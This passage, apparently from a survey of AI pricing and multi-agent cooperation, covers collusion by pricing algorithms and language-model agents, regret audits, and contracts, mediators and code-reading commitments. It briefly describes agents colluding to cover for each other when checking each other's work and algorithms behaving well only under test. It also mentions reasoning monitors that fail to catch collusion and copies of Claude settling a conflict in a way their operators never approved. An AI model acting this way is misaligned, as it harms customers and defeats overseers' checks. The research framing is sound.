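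Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. This would fit software gradually learning that undercutting is unprofitable. But even a station that changed its price every hour would make fewer than 9,000 changes in a year, far fewer than the Q-learning programs needed. Clark and Ershov note that commercial programs can shorten the process by training on past data first.

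The study can't show what the software had learned, or whether competitors were using the same product. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes in real time so that drivers can find cheap petrol. The same data let every station see its competitors' prices almost perfectly. Stations elsewhere may find it harder to detect a competitor's price cut.

Petrol may not be the only example. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others in which markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the German pattern, because firms may also use AI to find customers who will pay more.

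### What laboratory markets leave out

Most of these experiments keep the same sellers, costs and products throughout. In a real market, high prices attract new sellers, and large customers can bargain or buy elsewhere. But changing conditions do not necessarily prevent collusion. When Calvano and colleagues made demand vary at random, the average profit gain fell from 85% to 80%, and to 70% when the variation was larger.

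The agents in these markets also have few ways to compete except on price. A real seller can offer faster delivery or a secret discount to one customer, which rivals can't easily see or punish. But real sellers may also be able to communicate, which would let them agree on minimum prices as Anthropic's agents did.

With language models, the units in which an experimenter states prices can also affect the result, even though multiplying every price and cost by ten changes nothing in the economics of a market. In Tran and Yu's tests, the average price set by one prompted model, Qwen3-8B, was 186% of the way from the competitive price to the joint price in one currency, well above the joint price, and 98% of the way in the other. An agent that reacts to the size of the numbers in this way could look like a cartel member in one test and much less like one in the next.

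## High prices without threats, and audits of pricing data

A regulator needs evidence beyond high prices to prove that sellers are colluding. In *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, Harrington proposes examining the pricing algorithm, because its code contains its pricing strategy, whereas a court can't read a manager's mind. A regulator could then ban algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing rivals. Other researchers have developed a test that measures how much profit a seller passed up, using only that seller's data. The test also has to handle a harder case, since two sellers can keep prices near the monopoly level without threatening each other.

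### An audit of one seller's data

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes an audit that estimates a seller's swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret. This is the gain from replacing each price the seller used with a better one. For example, in the two-seller market with a unit cost of 1, suppose the rival always charges 5 and the audited seller can charge only 4 or 5. The audited seller's algorithm picks 5 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

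1. In every round, the seller records the probability that its algorithm gave to each price, the price it then drew, and how much it sold.
2. The auditor estimates what each price would have sold. For the price actually charged, the estimate is the sales divided by the probability of that price, and for every other price it is zero. At a price of 4 the seller sells 7 units, so the estimate for 4 is 70 in one round out of ten and zero in the other nine. This averages 7, the correct figure. The estimates for 5 average 5 units.
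3. The auditor assumes a cost and works out the profits. With a cost of 1, a price of 4 earns 21 and a price of 5 earns 20. Replacing 5 with 4 would gain 1 in 90% of rounds, and 4 has no better replacement, so the swap regret is 0.9 per round.
4. The auditor repeats this for every cost it considers possible and keeps the lowest result. If the cost could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the lowest regret is 0.54, at a cost of 1.2.
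5. The auditor adds a margin for statistical error, which is larger if the seller rarely used some of its prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the regulator's target. With a target of 0.2, this seller fails.

The factor of two allows for error in the estimate of regret. Given enough data, a seller will almost certainly pass if its true regret is at or below the target, and will almost certainly fail if its true regret is at least twice the target at every possible cost.

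### Why low swap regret leads to competitive prices

A seller that expects retaliation has a good reason not to undercut its rival, but the audit does not account for this. Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so a seller that stays at 5.5 for fear of a price war has the same regret, 2.53 a period, as one that never discovered that a cut would be profitable. A limit on swap regret is one way to order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices, and in a 1988 case the American judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order that.

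If every seller's swap regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the market played once. Threats have no effect in a market played once because there is no next round. In the linear duopoly, the only such equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 4.

Each seller can comply whatever the others do, because some algorithms have swap regret that vanishes under any market conditions. Prices may also move together without any seller failing the audit. For example, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, and Hartline and colleagues argue that no sensible rule could forbid them to charge more on weekdays. Hartline and colleagues are more suspicious of algorithms that learn how rivals would respond to a change of policy, because such algorithms can settle on prices that are not best replies in the current round.

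### Why external regret is too weak a test

External regret, which compares the seller only with its best single price, would be easier to keep low. Testing for it would be enough in the linear duopoly, but in other markets the test can miss collusion. In another example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuation of each product is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but seller 2 charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, matching seller 2's high price instead of undercutting it.

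Seller 1 earns 0.178 per buyer on average. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no external regret. But if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.191. Seller 1 profits enough from its information about low-value buyers that a test of external regret misses the collusion, but a test of swap regret detects it.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that external regret can fail as an audit test even if neither seller has private information. Many common algorithms, including multiplicative weights, rarely use a price whose total past profit is well below another's. They respond to the whole history, so they react slowly when a rival changes its behaviour. In one market, a rival can exploit this to raise both prices above the competitive level for a fixed share of the rounds.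 Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet both would pass the audit because their external regret vanishes.

A price is dominated if some other price would earn more whatever the rivals charge. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that an algorithm with vanishing swap regret stops using dominated prices if the difference in profit is large enough, but one with only vanishing external regret may keep using them.

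### Untried prices and the amount of data

The 2024 audit requires a seller to give every price on the list some chance of being drawn. A competitive seller might fail because it always charges 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 version removes this requirement by calculating pessimistic regret, the highest swap regret consistent with the record. If the seller never tried a price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as it did at the nearest lower price it tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

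For the seller that avoids 3.00, this assumption adds at most one cent of regret per unit. It adds much more for a seller that never experiments. Suppose that both sellers in the duopoly always charge 4 and sell 6 units each. The auditor must assume that one of them would also have sold 6 units at a price of 5 and earned 24, when it would actually have sold 4 units and earned 16. The seller appears to have a regret of at least 6, although its price is already the most profitable one. To pass, it has to try higher prices often enough to show that it sells less at them. Hartline and colleagues prove that their audit is at least as permissive as any other that reliably fails sellers with persistent swap regret.

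A seller can adapt almost any good algorithm for the audit by charging a random price in a small share of rounds. With a language-model agent, the operator would have to draw these prices outside the model. But random prices lose money, and the loss counts towards the seller's regret, so the seller can't use them too often. When they are rare, the audit needs an enormous amount of data.

Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the seller uses each at least 1% of the time, and the regulator wants 95% confidence with a regret target of 0.01. Under the published formula, the error margin alone exceeds the pass mark until the record covers about 42 billion rounds, which would take more than 1,300 years at one price a second. The formula allows for the worst case, and a sharper analysis might need far fewer rounds. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend the audit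 for online markets with very frequent sales. The audit would be of little use against language-model agents that reach high prices within a few hundred periods.

The audit also covers only what happened. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm passes if the competitive one comes up. No audit of the record alone could detect the collusive option, because the record contains nothing about the algorithm that didn't run.

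### Costs that the regulator doesn't know

The auditor gives the seller the benefit of the most favourable cost, so a wide range of possible costs can excuse a high price. In the linear duopoly, suppose that both sellers always charge 5.5. These are the regrets that an auditor with perfect knowledge of demand would calculate for one of them:

| Assumed unit cost | Best reply to 5.5 | Swap regret per period |
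|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true cost) | 4.375 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 4.875 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 5.375 | 0.03 |
| 3.25 | 5.5 | 0 |

If the regulator can't rule out a cost of 3.25, the most profitable cartel price looks perfectly competitive.

This can happen even when nobody lies about costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, giving each its true cost. The programs usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator considered costs up to 0.3 plausible.

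A regulator therefore has to investigate costs separately, as it would in an ordinary competition case. This is easier when a platform or software vendor supplies the algorithm, because the regulator can require the software to log the costs that sellers enter. But a seller might enter a false cost. The audit also assumes that each seller's cost stays constant throughout the record.

### A seller that never reacts

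The audit guarantees competitive prices only if every seller passes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when only one does. In the paper's basic market, two sellers have no costs, and a fixed number of customers buy from the cheaper one at any price up to 1. If the sellers charge the same price, they split the customers. With 100 possible prices, competition brings the price down to 0.02 or less, while a monopolist would charge 1.

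One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm with vanishing swap regret. The other draws its price from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what the learner does. Suppose first that it draws any price from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges p, it is cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25. The random seller then undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average, many times the competitive price, although the learner is competing as well as it can and the other seller is choosing at random.

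The fixed seller can do much better by choosing its probabilities carefully. Suppose that it charges the top price of 1 about 37% of the time and otherwise draws a lower price, so that the learner faces these odds:

| Learner's price | Chance that the fixed seller charges more | Learner's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.37 |

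The learner earns the same at all these prices, so a tiny extra probability on the top price makes 0.99 its best choice. It then makes the sale in 37% of rounds. In the other 63%, the fixed seller undercuts it at an average price of about 0.58, and so also earns 0.37 per round. Customers pay an average of 0.74 (exactly 2/e, where e is about 2.718). Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed nearly the same result for markets with up to 200 possible prices.

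Neither seller can gain by switching to another algorithm, except by an amount per round that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The learner faces the same odds in every round, so no strategy beats the best single price, which its algorithm finds. The fixed seller could take nearly every sale for a while by always charging 0.98, but the learner would lower its price in response. More generally, no strategy against an algorithm with vanishing swap regret earns more in the long run than the best fixed set of probabilities would earn if the other player replied to it as well as possible, a result reviewed in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026). This limit is not guaranteed against an algorithm with only vanishing external regret.

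High prices don't depend on getting the probabilities exactly right. If a rival faces any learner with vanishing external regret and earns at least as much as it would from random pricing, prices end up above the competitive level and the learner shares in the profit. To earn that much, the rival must often charge a high price, and the learner can profit by undercutting it in those rounds. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove only small guarantees, however. For random pricing, the guaranteed profit is about 1% of the monopoly profit, so the evidence for near-monopoly prices comes from the numerical calculations.

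### What the result depends on

In the paper's main scenario, the learner commits to its algorithm and its rival then optimises against it. The two algorithms are also an equilibrium if the sellers choose them at the same time. But each choice makes sense only if the other algorithm stays in place. For example, the fixed seller gives up sales today because it expects the learner to keep learning.

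The assumptions about customers matter more. They are that nobody stops buying when prices rise and that almost everyone goes to the cheaper seller. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the result to customers who sometimes choose the more expensive seller, provided they are sensitive enough to price, but total demand is still fixed. In the linear duopoly, where demand falls as prices rise, the fixed seller's best price is about 4.21, and the learner responds by charging 4.05. The fixed seller's profit rises only from 18 to 18.08. A seller that never reacts can therefore raise prices a little in this market, but they stay well below the joint price of 5.5.

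The proof is also limited to two sellers. If a second learner joined the basic market, the two learners would undercut each other whatever the fixed seller did, which should bring prices back down. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) argues more generally that any collusion that sustains high prices is fragile when some sellers defect. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in their basic market also fall with two sellers if both use multiplicative weights or a similar algorithm.

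### The disagreement over what to forbid

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that their example involves neither threats nor a failure to maximise profit, since each algorithm is a best reply to the other. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

Jason Hartline, lead author on both audit papers, disagrees in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026). He argues that collusion takes at least two parties and that any definition of it must leave each seller some reasonable way not to collude. In his view, the learner has done all that anyone could ask by finding the best reply to the market it faces, and only the fixed seller is behaving non-competitively. The fixed seller may be maximising its profit over the whole repeated game, but Hartline thinks regulation has to prevent that kind of optimisation.

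The audit would easily catch the fixed seller. With the learner charging 0.99, the fixed seller could have earned about 0.98 in every round by charging 0.98, but it earned 0.37, so its regret is about 0.61 per round by either measure. Both sides agree that prices become competitive if every seller has vanishing swap regret, but they disagree on whether a regulator can require this of every seller.

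In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the no-threats paper, says one way for a seller to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. A shop that never updates its prices and one that has calculated the best fixed probabilities may look alike to a regulator. Roth says he has no solution and that it is hard to decide what to rule out. Mallesh Pai, an economist at Rice University, similarly says that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator has little basis for objecting to a price.

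Hartline would ban every pricing algorithm that lacks vanishing swap regret, whatever the seller's motive. Hartline accepts that the ban would cover naive sellers as well as manipulative ones and may be difficult in practice. The 2025 paper argues that the burden would be light, because firms use pricing algorithms to maximise profit and good ones are readily available. This argument is reasonable for sellers that price badly by mistake. It is weaker for the fixed seller in the theorem, which earns 0.37 instead of almost nothing and so has a strong financial reason to keep pricing in a way that fails the audit. Hartline also told Quanta Magazine that the ban wouldn't prevent every bad outcome when pricing algorithms compete with people.

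### Other ways to inspect a pricing algorithm

Harrington suggests reading the source code, which could reveal a punishment strategy before it harms anyone. Hartline and colleagues object that this requires expensive experts and may expose trade secrets. It also works badly for neural networks, because their code shows little about how they will behave. The fixed seller in the no-threats theorem would pass any search for threats, because its program contains none.

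In a dynamic test, the regulator runs the algorithm on simulated market data and watches what it does, as researchers did with forced price cuts. But a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the situations the algorithm might meet in use. A firm could also design its algorithm to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with the emissions controls in its cars. If the agent is a language model, a regulator can also monitor the reasoning it writes before it sets a price, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) concludes that this is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

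In *Regulating Collusion*, Chassang and Ortner (2022) propose controlling prices directly by placing a second program, a "pricing wrapper", between the pricing algorithm and the market. The algorithm recommends a price, and the wrapper decides what to charge. The wrapper records the firm's costs, the recommended prices, the prices charged and the profits. For each price it has charged at each level of cost, it estimates how much more the firm would have earned by charging some other price, or by following the recommendation. These forgone earnings are called regret, and the wrapper adjusts its choices until both kinds approach zero.

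The regulator doesn't need to understand or approve the algorithm inside the wrapper. If the algorithm's recommendations earn more than any fixed rule that sets one price for each level of cost, the wrapper follows them most of the time, so a competitive firm loses little. If the algorithm keeps recommending a cartel price, the wrapper learns that undercutting earns more and does so. Unlike the audit, which detects high prices afterwards, the wrapper prevents them and allows the firm's costs to change. But it must try other prices to learn what they would earn, and a firm could report inflated costs to it. Chassang and Ortner note that their guarantees hold only in the long run, and they leave open how long the wrapper would take in a realistic market.

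The wrapper and the audit both treat competition as maximising the current round's profit, which can penalise sellers whose low prices help customers. For example, a new firm in the duopoly might charge 3.5 while its rival charges 4, because it expects its costs to fall as it gains experience. It gives up 0.5 in profit each period, which an auditor would count as regret. Chassang and Ortner consider letting firms include the future value of today's sales in the calculation. But firms could then also count the profit from avoiding a price war as a benefit of keeping prices high, so without limits on what they may count, the change would allow collusion again.

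## Making cooperation stable: repetition, reputation, contracts and mediators

Regulators audit pricing data to break up cooperation that hurts customers, but on a shared data service or a congested road they want agents to cooperate, even though each could gain by defecting. Recent language models rarely cooperate when they see only the payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six models into four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Five of the six defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth.

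Earlier studies linked defection to reasoning, the step-by-step working that many newer models produce before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as o1, and found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated play. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose how much to pay into a common fund and whether to join an institution that could punish free-riders. Reasoning models again cooperated less. But reasoning at the moment of choice can't fully explain defection, because Gemini 3 Flash also defected in the CoopEval games with its reasoning switched off. To explain this, Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced.

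### How each device changes the game

If agents pursue their operators' interests, a device for getting them to cooperate has to make cooperation an equilibrium. In the data-service game, each firm gets 3 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its firm gets 5 and the other firm gets 0.

Repetition can sustain cooperation when agents may meet the same partner again. Under the grim trigger from the pricing example, where one defection ends cooperation forever, an agent that defects gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if the probability of another round, δ, is at least 0.5. A milder strategy, tit for tat, copies the partner's last move. An agent that defects once against it and then cooperates again gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 in each round, so deterring this requires a δ of at least 2/3.

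With reputation, future partners who can see how an agent treated others retaliate in place of the old partner. This deters defection only if enough of them know about it. Suppose three quarters of future partners know about a past defection and defect in return, while the rest cooperate. After its first defection, an agent that always defects then averages 2 a round instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating, and δ again has to be at least 2/3 for cooperation to be stable. If only half of them know, the defector averages 3 a round, as much as a cooperator, and keeps the extra 2 from its first defection, so reputation doesn't deter it however long the game is likely to last.

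Partners also have to interpret a record correctly, because an agent that defects to punish a cheat gets a defection on its own record. Under the rule Tewolde and colleagues use in their proof, an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply the rule, an agent has to know about its partner's past partners, their past partners, and so on.

A contract changes the payoffs themselves. It can include the penalty of more than 2 that makes cooperation the better choice in this game, and the money can go to the other firm instead of a regulator. These are the payoffs if a defector has to pay the other firm 3:

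| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |
| **Agent A defects** | A gets 2, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each firm has a reason to sign, because it gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. But the contract has to bind both firms, because if only B has promised to cooperate, A can get 5 by defecting. Somebody must also be able to detect a defection and collect the payment, and the wording has to cover whatever the agents might do.

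A mediator is a third party that players can let act for them under a published rule. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by defecting itself and 0 by cooperating itself. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, so A gets the same as it would by defecting itself. A therefore never loses by delegating instead of defecting. This requires the mediator to control the action. If it only recommended cooperation and B followed the advice, A could defect and get 5.

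Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then with any of the four devices added, the game has an equilibrium in which the players reach that outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds only if the game is likely enough to continue, and reputation also needs the full chain of records. The bad equilibrium remains, though, because an agent that expects every other agent to defect and refuse all contracts can do no better than defect as well.

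### Which devices language models could use

CoopEval tests whether language models find these equilibria. Its games are a prisoner's dilemma, a traveller's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, a public goods game and a trust game. In the public goods game, each of three players can keep 1 point or put it into a pool that grows by half before they share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point from its own contribution. In the trust game, one player decides whether to give the other money to invest, and the other decides whether to share the returns.

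The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small open Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All are older than today's best models. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models could see the last three rounds. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design and voted for every design it approved of. The agents then played with the design that got the most votes. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

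Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate:

| Device | Average with equal numbers of each model | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, with past partners' records too | 0.23 | not measured |
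| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the six models start with equal shares of users, and over 1,000 steps users move to the models that earn more. Without a device, this drives out GPT-4o because the others exploit its cooperation. With repetition, contracts or mediators, the models that cooperate with each other take over. This is encouraging, because cooperation that depends on goodwill tends to disappear when agents compete for users. But the simulation included only these six models, and none was built to exploit a device.

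Reputation did badly, although it has nearly the same theoretical guarantee as the others. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last game than with one that had no record. They did worse when they saw more of the record, and in the prisoner's dilemma they tended to do better when the game was less likely to continue, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In 58% of their decisions under reputation, their reasoning mentioned uncertainty about what the other players intended. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts are easier for a model to use because they state the new incentives outright, whereas an agent has to work out what a history of play implies. The models also had no way to agree on which past actions should count against an agent, so a reputation system with clear published norms might do better.

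Mediators did worse than contracts at first, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The designs were usually sound, since delegating was an equilibrium under 80–89% of the proposed mediators in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Once selection had reduced the share of the weaker models, mediators did as well as contracts.

Contracts can also move money from one operator to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. That figure is very uncertain because each match-up had only three repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also remark that Claude was sometimes too nice under contracts. An operator should check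 what its agent signs, even if the agents as a group are doing well.

### Contracts that bind only the other side

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about contracts. They used a language model to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of one of six games. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. The most common games are the prisoner's dilemma (490 stories), chicken (379) and the stag hunt (317). In chicken, a player does best by being aggressive if the other side yields, but the result is disastrous if both are aggressive. In a stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst result.

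Across 15 models, copies of the same model that decided separately reached the highest total payoff in 61% of cases on average. In the prisoner's dilemmas they did so 47% of the time, far more often than the CoopEval results would suggest. Presenting the dilemmas as stories explains much of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with its copy in 98% of these dilemmas when it read the story, and in none when it saw only the payoffs. A regulator therefore can't assume that an agent that cooperates in a story will also cooperate if its operator presents the same problem as a table of profits. Results with copies also don't carry over to games between different models. Over all six games, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the highest total payoff 88% of the time with its copy, but 67% of the time with other models.

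Cobben and colleagues tested five devices on six of the models by adding a few sentences to each story. Without a device, the models reached the best outcome 62% of the time. Mediators raised this by 31 percentage points and contracts by only 3. The names hide what the two studies actually tested:

| | Tewolde and colleagues | Cobben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | Every player signs, and payments depend on each player's action | The story says that the other side has bound itself |
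| **Mediator** | Chooses the action for agents that delegate | Privately recommends an action |

A contract that binds only the other side can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because the unbound agent still gains by defecting. In chicken, telling both drivers that the other is bound to swerve makes crashes more likely, because a driver who believes this does best to drive straight on. When Cobben and colleagues did this, crashes rose from 6% to 38%. They rose to 26% when each driver had only a message saying that the other would swerve. If the contracts had really bound both drivers, no crash could have happened. Cobben and colleagues also tested agreements that penalise both sides, which are closer to what CoopEval calls a contract.

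The large gain from mediators also needs a different explanation, because advice to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma gives a selfish agent no reason to do so. The added text described the mediator as respected and independent, and said that its recommendation balanced the organisation's interests with wider stability. Much of the gain in these dilemmas probably came from the models' willingness to follow advice from a source described as respectable. An operator could remove that effect by telling its agent to ignore recommendations. The mediator always recommended the best joint action, so the test doesn't show whether models would follow harmful advice as readily. In games where the players only need to match their choices, a recommendation can work even for selfish agents, as the coin toss did for the two firms choosing a negotiating format.

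### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents could also make commitments by showing each other how they will decide. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action, and no player gains by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. But if two equally cooperative programs of this kind differ at all in wording, both defect.

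*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a sturdier program, which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. If a proof of mutual cooperation existed, both would find it and cooperate, which would make the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, the statement is true" can prove the statement itself. The copies therefore find a proof that they will both cooperate. No other program can exploit them, because no valid proof exists that a defector will cooperate.

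Such proofs are hard to find for realistic programs. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. Language models may analyse code more reliably, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code.

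A reader can support cooperation even if some of its predictions are wrong. Suppose it cooperates whenever it predicts that the other program will, and its predictions are right with probability a. A program that cooperates with it earns 3a on average, and one that defects earns a + 5(1 − a). Cooperating earns more if a is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88%, cooperating earns 2.64 and defecting earns 1.48. However, the 239 programs came from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader.

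Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested deception in a separate experiment. Copies of the model Kimi K2 played ten matches against each other and wrote a new program for each match. From the second match on, they could read the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Only agents instructed to deceive used feints, but they did not earn much more than their opponents.

Commercial agents can seldom read each other's code. An agent's behaviour depends on a neural network's weights and on private instructions, and an operator could show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also model partial transparency, where an agent knows only some facts about its partner, such as its model family. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, both at equilibrium and after selection. But partial information can mislead. Tewolde reports that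 language models cooperate more when told that their partner makes similar decisions. The models reacted almost as strongly to random similarity scores as to meaningful ones, and tended to overestimate how similar other models were to themselves. An exploiter could pose as a copy to take advantage of this.

### Agents that influence how others learn

A learning agent can also become more cooperative because of how its partner treats it. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what the other agent learns, as well as their immediate payoff. A partner that plays tit for tat, for example, can teach a patient learner that constant cooperation earns 3 a round and constant defection only about 1.

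The same method can teach an agent to accept a bad deal. Suppose that the shaper always defects after the learner defects, and cooperates only 70% of the time after the learner cooperates. These are the long-run averages:

| Learner's habit | Learner earns | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Alternate | 1.9 | 2.65 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

A learner that tries each habit for long enough will settle on cooperation, although the shaper takes most of the benefit. A learner that minimises external regret would defect, because it takes the shaper's moves as given. In the pricing theorem without threats, the fixed-price seller influences its rival in a similar one-sided way and profits from the rival's learning.

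*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) was the first study to test whether one learning language model agent, the shaper, can influence another's learning through play alone. It found that the shaper can, in tests that included games where it sought an advantage for itself and games where it encouraged cooperation. A regulator that tests a model before release would miss this influence, because it affects what the model learns afterwards.

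Agents can also influence each other by argument. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a small model on cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue, and placed it in a team with four copies of the original model. The team debated and voted on each move in a prisoner's dilemma against another team. Teams cooperated in 62.2% of rounds with the trained agent and 24.8% without it. When the trained agent could announce its vote but not argue for it, teams cooperated in 38% of rounds.

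This method takes few resources and can spread cooperation among agents that a regulator or developer can't retrain. But Hsing and colleagues removed retaliatory reasoning from the training data, so the trained agent may keep recommending cooperation to a team that a rival is exploiting. An operator could presumably use similar training to make an agent that argues for a cartel.

### Who is left outside the agreement

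In the two-seller market, the competitive price is 4, but the sellers would jointly prefer 5.5. If one charges 5.5, the other gains at most 2.53 by undercutting it. A contract that makes a seller pay its rival 3 for charging less than 5.5 would remove this incentive and make 5.5 an equilibrium, even if the sellers interact only once. A mediator that sets prices for sellers can also make 5.5 an equilibrium. It charges 5.5 for both sellers if both delegate to it, and 4 for a seller that delegates alone. If one seller delegates, the other earns 20.25 by delegating too and at most 18 by refusing. A shared pricing service could act as this mediator without any threat of a price war. A court might refuse to enforce the contract, but software could enforce it without a court by holding a deposit from each seller.

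Developers sometimes have AI agents check each other's work, and collusion is a danger here as well as in cartels, because the checks fail if the agents cover for one another. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if each agent is tempted to report the other, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma in which they cooperate by both staying silent. The developer wants them to defect. The greater transparency that helps the two firms share a data service would help these agents collude, which is a reason to limit what they can learn about each other.

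A regulator therefore has to count the effects on people who are not players in the game. If moderate use of the data service also keeps it fast for other customers, the firms' agreement helps everyone. When the two sellers raise their prices from 4 to 5.5, their customers lose much more than the sellers gain. CoopEval would give both agreements a perfect score because it counts only the players' payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion for this reason. The people left out can include the agents' operators, as when copies of Claude settled their conflict with a tournament that no operator had approved.

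Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each device, like the documents AI companies publish with new models. The card would describe what the device requires and guarantees, which version the designers tested, and which safety failures they saw. A regulator could ask that the card include outsiders' payoffs, and then allow the device only for some purposes. For example, a booking platform might publish how often each agent cancels reservations, so that restaurants can turn away the worst offenders, but not show competing restaurants each other's prices.

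## Mechanism design: setting rules for agents that pursue their own goals

Contracts and mediators work only for agents that agree to use them. A regulator, or a platform that hosts a market, can instead set rules for everyone who takes part. Mechanism design is the theory of choosing such rules. It reverses equilibrium analysis by starting with the outcome the designer wants and looking for rules that lead self-interested players to produce it. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction or a schedule of fines, that turns the players' actions into outcomes and payments.

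Players usually know things the designer doesn't, such as how much they are willing to pay. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each player does best by reporting this information honestly. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the idea to papers Leonid Hurwicz published in 1972 and 1973.

### Honest bids and the revelation principle

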